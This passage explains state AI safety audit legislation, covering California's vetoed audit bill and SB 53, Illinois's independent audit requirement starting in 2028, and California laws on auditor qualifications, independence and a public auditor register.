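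In 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed a California bill that would have required annual outside audits. SB 53, a later bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, omitted this requirement, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains. Wiener has predicted that audit requirements could return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

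Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting on 1 January 2028. Developers will publish redacted summaries, and state officials will receive the full reports. But the audits will check whether a company follows its own safety framework, so a developer with a vague one could pass easily. Readers would need to know what the framework promises as well as the audit result.

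An audit's reliability also depends on who conducts it. Many of the people Fischer and colleagues interviewed wanted a central, independent body to issue labels but struggled to name one, and nearly half worried that such a body might not be objective. California passed two laws relevant to this concern in 2026, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. One directs a state agency to set rules on the qualifications and independence of organisations that verify AI systems. The other creates a public register of AI auditors, who from 2029 must meet independence requirements and keep their records for at least ten years.
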